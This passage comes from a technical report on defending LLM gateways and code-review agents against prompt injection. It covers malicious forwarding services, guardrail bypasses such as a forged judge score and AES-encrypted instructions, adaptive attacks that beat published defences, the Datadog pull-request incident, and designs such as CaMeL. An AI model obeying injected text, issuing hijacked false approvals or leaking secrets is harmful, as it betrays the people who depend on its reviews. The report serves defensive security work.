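An organisation that rents its gateway has to trust the operator as well as the software. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free services that forward calls to model providers. The figures of 9 and 18 services mentioned earlier come from this survey.

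According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each service, connected a coding agent in an isolated environment and gave it a random selection of tasks. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate AI agent then examined the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a service as malicious only if it changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package. They also sent decoy credentials through the services and watched for anyone using them.

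| Behaviour | Paid services (of 28) | Free services (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a decoy Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a decoy key | 0 | 1 |

One service behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another inserted code only when an agent was working on a Rust or Go project and could run commands without asking for permission. A short test would have missed both, and others may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

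These rates don't apply to a gateway that an organisation runs itself, because the study excluded gateways run by companies for their own use. It also did not test LiteLLM, and most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Even for paid services, the rate is very uncertain. One of the 28 was malicious, which is 3.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 18 percent. The study also gives no rate for altered verdicts, because it would not have counted a service that changed only ordinary text as malicious.

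Two further experiments are more relevant to a company's own gateway. The researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. A provider key stolen from LiteLLM could be used the same way. The researchers also set up poorly secured gateways, some with weak passwords, and recorded more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to access them. Other people's traffic later passed through these gateways, exposing 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of the sessions, the agent could run commands without asking, so whoever controlled the gateway could have run commands on those users' machines.

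Liu and colleagues also tested client-side defences. A filter that allowed downloads and package installations only from approved lists stopped all the ordinary attacks and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands. But attackers who knew about the filter got around it every time, for example by putting their code on an approved site. The filter would not detect an altered verdict, because a verdict isn't a command.

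### Which measures would have contained the attacks

No single measure would have stopped all the LiteLLM attacks. The table compares three measures, assuming that the organisation was running a vulnerable version or, for the poisoned packages, would otherwise have installed one.

| Attack | Release pinned by checksum | Separate administration network | Outbound connections limited to approved providers |
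|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned packages | Prevents installation | No effect | Keeps stolen secrets from leaving |
| Database flaw | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ordinary user to administrator | No effect | Blocks the attack | Limits it, but does not stop the takeover |
| Connection test | No effect | Blocks the attack | Keeps the key from leaving |
| Redirected provider call | No effect | No effect | Keeps the key from leaving |

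Pinning means installing the same release until someone deliberately changes it. According to a LiteLLM statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the March attack did not affect the official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) because its components were pinned. The pin should use a checksum, a hash of the software, because a version label can be moved to different code. Projects that had pinned Trivy's action by label received the malicious code. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM lists checksums for the releases it had verified.

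Pinning can leave known flaws unpatched. A team that waits a week before installing any new release would have avoided the poisoned packages, which were available for only hours, but it would still have been unpatched when the first attempts on the database flaw came, about a day and a half after disclosure. It makes sense to delay installing ordinary releases but install security fixes quickly, after checking where they came from. Recent entries in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) include a way to check that a container image was signed by LiteLLM's release process. The March attackers bypassed that process by publishing directly to PyPI, so a similar check on the packages could have exposed the poisoned ones, though not if the attackers had controlled the release process itself.

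A separate administration network lets ordinary tenants reach only the functions that call models. To block the chain that Obsidian found, an organisation would also have to issue keys centrally instead of letting users create their own. The filter that enforces the limit on tenants should be outside the gateway, because the gateway's own access checks can fail. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49468* describes a flaw in which LiteLLM checked permission for one function while the server ran another. This could give people who had not logged in access to administrator functions. An outside filter that checked the function actually requested should have blocked this even before the fix in version 1.84.0.

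This separation does not protect functions that tenants need. The database flaw was in the check that every model call goes through, so the remedies were to upgrade quickly and to keep the whole gateway off the public internet. An operator can also turn off unused features. For example, a gateway used only for model calls does not need LiteLLM's tool endpoint, which had a flaw that let outsiders open a session with any made-up token (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-3479*, 2026).

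Limiting outbound connections would have helped in most of these cases because the gateway needs to contact only a few providers. The list of allowed destinations should name the organisation's own provider addresses rather than an entire cloud service, where an attacker can open an account and receive the data. The limit also has to cover build machines and developers' laptops, since the March packages stole secrets wherever someone installed them.

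A leaked key is less useful to an attacker if it expires soon. The billing pipeline's virtual key could expire when the review ends. Provider keys are harder to limit this way, and many work until someone revokes them. Some cloud providers issue temporary credentials instead, but an intruder who is still in the gateway can keep requesting new ones. The Trivy case shows why an organisation should remove the intruder first and then replace all the exposed keys at once.

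### Running the data path in attested hardware

Even with all these measures, a pipeline cannot detect whether the gateway has changed the provider's answer. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, but in April 2026 they knew of no major provider that did so for tool calls. Even with signing, the gateway could still read the prompts.

Xie and colleagues designed a gateway called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. The code that carries requests and responses runs in an enclave, a protected part of the server that even its administrator cannot read or change. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. A small program on the client compares that fingerprint with the one for the code the client audited, and sends nothing unless they match.

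The enclave then forwards the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response, changing neither. Login checks, account selection and billing stay on the ordinary server, which never receives the readable text. The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting tool calls, replacing software packages, rewriting only under certain conditions and searching for secrets. All four worked on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS.

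AEGIS adds little delay. For a short request, the median was 5.7 milliseconds; forwarding the request accounted for 3.7 and the protection for 2.0. The total rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for 4 megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Cloudflare's code reviews usually take minutes, so a reviewer could make dozens of calls through AEGIS without a noticeable slowdown.

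In the billing pipeline, AEGIS would stop an intruder on the gateway's ordinary server from rewriting a verdict. The intruder could still block the call, but the pipeline would then record no verdict. AEGIS would have done much less against the key thefts at LiteLLM, because it also keeps provider keys on the ordinary server. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can use them, but have not built this.

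The server still sees the size and timing of each message. Earlier research has shown that an observer can reconstruct some of a model's text from the lengths of its encrypted pieces. A verdict could be even easier to infer, because "approve" is one letter longer than "reject". AEGIS does not pad messages to hide such differences, but a pipeline could use verdict codes of equal length.

Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is safe, so someone has to audit it. The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has only 851 lines of code. In a small test with ten planted faults, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The design also assumes the enclave hardware is sound, and it does not address physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour.

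The main difficulty for a company gateway is that AEGIS keeps the text unreadable and unchanged, so the gateway can no longer scan prompts with guardrails, remove personal data, translate between providers' formats or log full conversations. Moving these functions into the enclave would restore them but add far more code to audit. Counted the same way, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source alternative, which processes messages inside its enclave, has 10,434. The attestation would also no longer show that the provider's answer arrived unchanged, only that the approved code had processed it.

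The alternative is to move the checks to the client. This would be hard to enforce for coding assistants on hundreds of laptops, but an automated review pipeline is a single program under the company's control. The pipeline can scan the content before encrypting the request and log the full answer after decrypting it. A company could therefore send its review calls through an attested gateway and keep an ordinary gateway with guardrails for all other calls.

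## Detecting injected instructions at the gateway

Guardrails run in roughly the same order whether a company puts them in the gateway or in the review pipeline. Software first cleans up a copy of the text and marks the parts that outsiders wrote. It then looks for known attack wording, may use a second model to assess the text, and finally checks the response. These checks stop careless attackers far more often than attackers who have studied them.

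### Cleaning up and marking the text

A filter that searches for a phrase will miss it if the attacker swaps one letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, puts an invisible character in the middle, or encodes the phrase in Base64. The gateway should therefore normalise the text first, converting such variants to one standard form. Unicode has standard forms that turn full-width letters into ordinary ones, but they keep a Cyrillic "а" distinct from a Latin "a", so the gateway needs a separate table of lookalikes. Only the scanner should get the normalised copy, because decoding and replacing characters would change the code under review.

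The pipeline has to mark the untrusted text because the gateway receives a finished prompt and cannot identify which sentences came from the ticket. The simplest method is to put a label before and after the untrusted text and tell the model that everything in between is material to judge. Microsoft uses a set of these methods called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One form of spotlighting inserts a chosen character between all the words, so the mark runs through the whole text and an attacker cannot end it early with a forged label. This works better for a customer's complaint than for code, because changing the spaces makes a program harder to read and, in a language such as Python, can change its structure.

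Another method is to keep the untrusted text out of the prompt. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, recommends writing the text to a file and telling the model to open it. The text then reaches the model as tool output, which has less authority than a user's request. A company that does this should check that its gateway scans tool output, since LiteLLM lets an administrator exempt tool output from scanning.

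### Training a model to rank its instructions

Marks help only if the model acts on them, so providers train models to rank instructions by source. The system's owner comes first, then the user, and tool output and documents normally have no authority. Developers create training examples in which these sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to send an email. The training rewards summarising the page and penalises sending the email.

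Two published methods apply this idea to the split between a task and its data. StruQ puts the task and data in separately marked fields and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the task field. Meta SecAlign trains the model to prefer a good answer over a bad one to the same injected prompt.

Either way, the model only tends to follow the ranking, and Ye and colleagues found that the wording of an injected command can outweigh its label. The ranking also applies only to instructions, so it doesn't protect against false claims.

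### Patterns and classifiers

A pattern check looks for fixed words or expressions. It is fast and uses little compute, but it misses polite requests like those in the GitLost attack.

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, here harmless and hostile. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines three: PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector. All three are versions of BERT, a small language model, with extra training on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each text, and the gateway blocks or flags any text whose score passes a threshold.

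Code review is difficult for these filters. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared several guardrails and found that they commonly flagged harmless code-review prompts. Code probably resembles an attack more than ordinary prose does, because it contains shell commands, comments phrased as instructions and words such as "override".

One false alarm can also stop a whole review. An agent that opens files usually resends the entire conversation with every call. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, which documents the AISIX gateway, explains that the default setting scans the whole conversation each time, so one old message that matches a rule blocks every later call. An alternative setting scans only what is new since the model's last reply. This avoids the repeated block, but a filter could miss an instruction that an attacker split between two files if the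 agent opens them in different turns.

### A second model as a guardrail

A general-purpose model used as a guardrail can classify text by its meaning as well as its wording, so it may recognise an injection that pattern matching misses. But it receives the suspicious text in the same token sequence as its own instructions, so the text can inject instructions into the guardrail too.

*Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) demonstrated this on OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of checks released four days earlier. Two of the checks prompted a model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, to rate its confidence that a text was an attack, and blocked any text rated above a set threshold. McCauley and Schulz first submitted a web page containing a plain injection. The model rated its confidence that the page was malicious at 95 percent, and the guardrail blocked the page.

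They then added a passage that imitated the guardrail's own report and gave a score just below the real threshold. The page passed, and the agent tried to send out the secret. The same trick worked on the check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In that case, the researchers confirmed the cause by lowering the real threshold slightly. The guardrail blocked the text again, so the model had evidently copied the attacker's score.

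McCauley and Schulz conclude that a judge model is vulnerable whenever the model it protects is, but they tested only one small model, now old, with one kind of forgery. An attacker facing two different models needs a single text that works on both, which is harder than fooling one. Still, Unit 42 separately found that an automated search could produce natural-looking text that made judge models approve policy violations.

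This trick would not work on a guardrail that returns a probability calculated inside a classifier instead of a number the model writes out, though that guardrail could still misjudge the text.

### Checking the response

A response check examines what the model is about to do. It can flag a link to an unfamiliar server or a tool call that the task does not need, however the attacker worded the instruction. Claude Code's default permission mode, auto mode, checks both the model's input and its output. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls.

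This is more useful for a reviewer with tools than for one that returns only a verdict, because an approval from a hijacked reviewer looks the same as a legitimate one.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead designs the attack around the defence, watches what happens and tries again. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way, some against injection and some against jailbreaks.

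Their automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed some texts, scored how well each one worked, and used the best to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The table gives the automated results for the injection defences whose success rates are comparable with those elsewhere in this section.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
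|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between task and data | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the uninjected answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Score the text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
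| PIGuard | Scores the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign. A team that looked only at those figures would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

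Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's request as a required step in the user's task, such as a log entry demanded by company policy. Repeating the task to the model does not help, because the request appears to be part of it. The injected text is also hard to detect because it looks like an ordinary office note, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine notes. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

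The automated attacker received each detector's score after every attempt, an advantage that someone submitting a merge request usually lacks. A pipeline should not show submitters which guardrail objected or how strongly, though they could still practise on a private copy of a public detector. The human attackers also did well with limited feedback. Together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

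Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, but AI can now supply some of it. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences, including MELON and the more recent DRIFT, and write attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50 to 60 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth running, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

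### Injection resistance of 2026 models

Newer models resist known attacks much better. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, two months before Fable 5.2. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, supplied the benchmark and the attackers for all but the browser test.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Without injection safeguards | With them |
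|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmark, 37 scenarios | Recorded attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger version, trained for longer | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
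| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Trained on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on Opus 4.7, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0%, 0 scenarios |

The probes were the only safeguards, except in the browser test, which used all of auto mode. The browser test's result of zero offers limited reassurance, because the attackers had developed their texts against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode.

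The coding rows are the closest to code review. The recorded attacks had a success rate of only 0.3 percent against Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios after 15 attempts, but the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios even with the probes on. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact deployment or get 200 tries. That is true of a stranger attacking a company's private pipeline, but less so of someone attacking a public project that keeps its review prompt and settings in the repository.

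A fallback explains much of the high attack success rate in coding. When a separate Anthropic classifier flags a request as possibly containing dangerous cybersecurity content, the request is sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger coding test. Attacks succeeded in almost nine in ten of those requests, and in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups may have contained different attacks, so the comparison is not exact. The fixed benchmark of recorded attacks did not reveal this weakness, because the fallback model did no worse on it than Fable 5.1.

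A security reviewer's requests could trigger the same fallback, although Anthropic says the classifier allows people to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The company in the billing example would then depend on how well a model it had not chosen resists injection. It should also check whether the probes protect its calls, since Anthropic says they run in many of its products, and these may not include the company's own reviewer.

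Other models did worse on the recorded attacks. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and 24 to 53 percent for most of the rest. Anthropic tested its own models without protections specific to injection, while the others may have had some. Results for the same model also depend on the benchmark version. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card reports 4.8 percent, but by then Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had begun including fallbacks.

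OpenAI's August figures show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05 percent of the attacks that an automated attacker sent through chat succeeded against the GPT-5.6 Sol model. When the instructions were in content that an agent processed, attacks succeeded an average of 3.77 percent of the time against Sol and slightly less often against two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. A reviewer faces indirect attacks. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because the attacks and scenarios were different.

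### How many alarms are real

A detector can have a low error rate and still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile calls are rare. Suppose a gateway handles 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. If its detector catches 95 percent of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, it will flag about 1,000 harmless calls a day and about 10 hostile ones.

- Hostile calls flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
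- Harmless calls flagged: 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9

The detector flags about 1,010 calls a day, of which 9 or 10 are real. In general, if *h* of *N* calls are hostile, the detector catches a share *d* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*))

Here, 0.94 percent of the alarms are real. Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless calls.

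Blocking flagged calls automatically saves the work of checking them by hand but interrupts reviews. If a reviewer made 20 calls per review and each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 18 percent of harmless reviews would have at least one call blocked, and developers would soon ask for an exemption.

The same detector is more useful when it scans only the riskiest calls. If all 10 hostile calls are among 2,000 that contain text from outside the company, scanning only those 2,000 gives about 20 false alarms a day and still catches the same 9 or 10 hostile calls. The gateway could pick out these calls by virtual key if the pipeline used a separate key for outside contributions.

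Sending every alarm to a second detector also helps. If that detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 19 alarms a day would remain, 9 of them real. Assuming independence is optimistic, since code that confuses one detector may well confuse another.

The 95 percent detection rate is also optimistic if attackers adapt. If they get past the detector nine times in ten, the same gateway would flag about 1,000 calls a day, of which on average one would contain a real injection.

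### Text that no guardrail scans

Even when every guardrail is running, some text passes through a gateway unread, for example because it is encrypted. A gateway can decode Base64 before scanning, but Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a web page with instructions encrypted using AES, a standard strong cipher. The page also contained the key and directions for decryption, so the model could write and run a program to decrypt the text. The instructions then appeared as the output of the model's own code, which the model trusted more than the page. Asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise such a page could leak the user's chat history. Adversa AI reported the problem in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on August 19.

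Ordinary classifiers don't decrypt the text they scan, so they can't read encrypted instructions. They could look for the decryption directions, which have to be readable, but code that decrypts data is common in legitimate repositories. The attack would fail on both reviewers in the billing example because neither can run programs, but a reviewer that runs code to test it would be vulnerable. Adversa AI recommends restricting any subsequent tool call whose contents come from fetched or decrypted text.

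API7's documentation is unusually frank about the gaps in its own gateway:

| What AISIX does not scan | How a review could be affected |
|---|---|
| Files that a tenant uploads or downloads | A CV or a long diff sent as a file reaches the provider unchecked |
| Reasoning that the model generates | A secret copied into the reasoning passes the output check |
| Encrypted fields from the provider | Masking the readable summary leaves the same text in the encrypted copy |
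| Streamed messages of an unfamiliar type | The client receives their contents unchecked |

In OpenAI's batch format, which runs large numbers of calls at a discount, the prompts are in an uploaded file and the request to start the job contains only the file's ID. AISIX scans the request but not the file, so a company that reviewed its changes overnight this way would have guardrails switched on but its prompts would go unscanned. The usage record would not show the problem, because its guardrail fields are empty for file transfers. API7 advises scanning files before they reach the gateway.

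When a provider streams an answer, it sends the text in pieces as the model writes it. If the gateway forwards each piece immediately, the client may receive the start of a forbidden answer before the scanner reaches the end. AISIX holds the pieces until it has checked them, and by default it blocks any answer that exceeds the buffer, which is often 256 kilobytes. An operator can choose to release such an answer instead, but the rest of it then goes out unscanned, and the gateway does not record this as a bypass. A review pipeline has little reason to stream, since nobody is waiting to read the verdict as the model writes it.

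A guardrail's configuration can leave requests unchecked without the operator realizing it. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to one model does not run when a request names a group that contains the model, even if the gateway then picks that model. A team that set up a group for fallback could lose that protection without changing the guardrail. Monitor mode logs what a guardrail would have blocked but lets it through. This is useful for measuring false alarms on real traffic, but anyone who checks only whether the guardrail exists could mistake it for protection.

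The simplest way to find gaps in guardrail coverage is to choose a harmless test phrase that every guardrail should block and send it along each route the pipeline uses.

### Hostile pull requests at Datadog

Detection worked at Datadog, a software-monitoring company, in February 2026, although other things also limited the damage. Datadog's detector, BewAIre, checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and reads events from GitHub rather than gateway traffic. It analyzes each change in two stages with language models, labels it benign or malicious with reasons, and sends the malicious ones to the security team.

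On February 27, hackerbot-claw, an account that claimed to be an AI agent, opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. One of the file names contained a hidden command, partly encoded in Base64. An automated workflow in the repository copied the names of changed files into a script, so the build machine would run any command in those names. The attack did not use prompt injection.

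BewAIre raised an alarm 33 seconds after the pull request opened, but the attacker's command had already run at 17 seconds and failed. The attacker tried again 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked. Two minutes after that, the attacker used the workflow's access to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Hamsen and colleagues say BewAIre also flagged the second pull request, but no person could realistically have stepped in before the commit. The alarms let the team find the faulty workflow and merge a fix the same day.

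About two hours after the first pull request, the attacker posted prompt injections in two issues in another repository, where a workflow used Claude to assign incoming issues to teams. In one issue, the attacker told the model to label every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The attacker had evidently read the workflow's prompt, because they tried to cancel some of its defensive instructions by name. Claude identified both injections as attacks and carried on with its task. Both were blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the refusals are weak evidence about how the model would handle a text like the one in GitLost.

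Datadog does not give BewAIre's false-alarm rate. If the rate were 1 percent, BewAIre would produce about 100 false alarms a week, which a security team could manage. Running the detector once per pull request, rather than on every model call, keeps the number down.

The attacker ran a command successfully but gained little because Datadog had already restricted the workflow. The workflow could write to the repository but could not change the main branch or approve a pull request, and it had no important secrets to steal.

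## Limiting what a reviewer can read and do

A company can restrict its reviewers as Datadog restricted its workflow, by assuming some attacks will succeed and working out what a hijacked reviewer could then read, change or send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends looking for the most serious outcome an agent can cause before a person or another system has to make a decision. In the billing example, that outcome is a harmful change to the refund code, because the pipeline merges a change as soon as both reviewers approve it.

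### The Agents Rule of Two

The Rule of Two that Microsoft recommends comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which lists three properties an agent can have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises giving an agent at most two of these three properties in one session. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If an agent needs all three, its actions need approval from a person or another reliable check. The lethal trifecta describes only data leaks, but property C also covers actions such as merging code.

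By a strict reading, both billing reviewers have all three properties.

| Model | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: acting or communicating | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reviewer | The change and the ticket | The refund code, which its approval can alter | Its approval counts towards an automatic merge | The automatic merge |
| Security reviewer | The same, plus any file it opens | The whole repository and any keys on its machine | Approval, published findings and network access | The automatic merge, the keys, the network and publication |
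| CV scorer | Applicants' CVs | Sick-leave cases, if it can open them | A score that applicants may learn | The sick-leave cases |

Neither reviewer can give up A, because its job is to read other people's text. The generator's input is easier to restrict. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author. The company running the generator could similarly keep customers' own words out of the tickets the generator works from.

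Meta warns that the rule doesn't address less severe results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A false approval is also misinformation, but it becomes more serious when a program acts on it, as the automatic merge does.

Meta also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. For example, the security reviewer could look up a library's documentation online, then permanently lose its network access before it opens private files. However, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows that if an agent reads untrusted text, then loses its sending tool, then reads a secret, the secret is safe, but an injection can still make the agent send any private data that was in its memory from the start. The security reviewer would therefore have to start browsing with no private data in its prompt, and that means leaving out the refund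 code too.

Dongol also proved a more general result, using software that checks every step of a proof. Suppose the system permanently removes every tool an injection could call, and does so before or at the first read of untrusted content. Then the attacker could also have caused any remaining leak, with some input, even if the model had ignored all injected instructions.

The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call, that every call passes through a trusted monitor, and that the attacker cannot observe timing. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, but the security reviewer chooses each file as it goes. The proof covers only leaks, so it does not rule out a false approval.

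### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. In the simplest of its designs that suit a reviewer, a model without tools reads the input and can return only typed fields.

In the paper's CV example, an ordinary program sends each CV to a separate model call. The model returns fields such as years of experience and highest degree, or just a score, and the program rejects anything else. The program then ranks the applicants by those fields. A hidden instruction in a CV can still exaggerate that applicant's experience, but it can't discredit other applicants or trigger a tool call. The strict verdict format applies the same idea to code.

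The drawback is that the ranking comes without a written explanation. To add one safely, a separate model that never reads the CVs can write a template with blanks for the program to fill in from the fields.

Tasks with several steps need a planner. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives only the trusted request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as `$VAR`, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without reading the answer itself. An injection therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the stored answer, for example by replacing an email address with the attacker's.

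GitHub uses a simpler separation in its Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. By default, the agent gets no secrets and only read-only GitHub tools. It can propose a comment or a code change, but a separate job with its own limited permissions posts the comment or makes the change after an AI check. This did not prevent GitLost, in which private text leaked through a permitted comment.

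### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds value tracking to the dual LLM pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A CaMeL version of the security review could work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the request to review merge request 482 and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the change, asks for findings, posts a comment and submits a verdict.
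2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the fetched code with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the code and returns its findings. The interpreter records that the findings depend on the code.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. It could refuse to post a comment if anyone who can see the comment is not a permitted reader of everything the comment depends on.

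This check could have stopped the GitLost comment. Unlike a pattern scanner, it also works no matter how an attacker encodes a secret, because the label stays with the value even when its characters change.

But a reviewer's verdict is also a value, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can still determine which of a plan's existing branches runs. Any review plan has to contain a branch for approval and one for rejection, so CaMeL could stop a hijacked reviewer from leaking the repository and still deliver its false approval.

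### Measured security and lost tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that rewrote each injection up to six times, with no feedback except whether each version had worked. With no defence, 52.4 percent of attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded. The detector PIGuard reduced this to 28.0 percent. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict the agent to actions that fit the user's request, reduced it to 7.7 and 6.4 percent.

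CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. DRIFT lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent lowered it by at most 7 points, as did ROPE, a 2026 system that tracks where values come from. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

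Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to outside text. On the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the original fixed attack worked 87.5 percent of the time on such tasks, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent on the two kinds of task with more specific instructions. The generator in the billing example is probably more exposed than either reviewer, because it is asked to do whatever a ticket says, while the reviewers are asked to review a merge request.

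Even if every agent in a pipeline uses CaMeL, the connections between them can be unsafe. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent didn't act on the instruction, but it copied the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. A review pipeline has the same flaw if it copies the generator's description of a change into the reviewer's instructions.

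Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for trusted instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows attack success rates over 949 attempts per model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
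| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These attacks were not adapted to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so its row does not show what CaMeL adds. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies, such as when untrusted data decides which of two trusted values the program uses.

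On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most of the tasks that failed because of these defenses needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read a result. Security reviews often need such steps, since a suspicious function leads the reviewer to another file. A plan could allow for some of them with a loop that opens a limited number of files chosen by the quarantined model.

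CaMeLoT, another 2026 successor, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan's program into a map of possible steps, then uses a model checker to search every path for a broken rule. For example, a company could require tests to run before any merge. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which can revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

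### What the gateway can enforce for each key

A virtual key is a convenient place to attach limits, as long as tasks with different needs don't share one. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, and an alert when a key is used from a new address or for a kind of call the workflow has never made. The two billing reviewers should have separate keys because only one of them needs tools.

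| Limit | Possible setting for the billing reviewers | What a hijacked reviewer or attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
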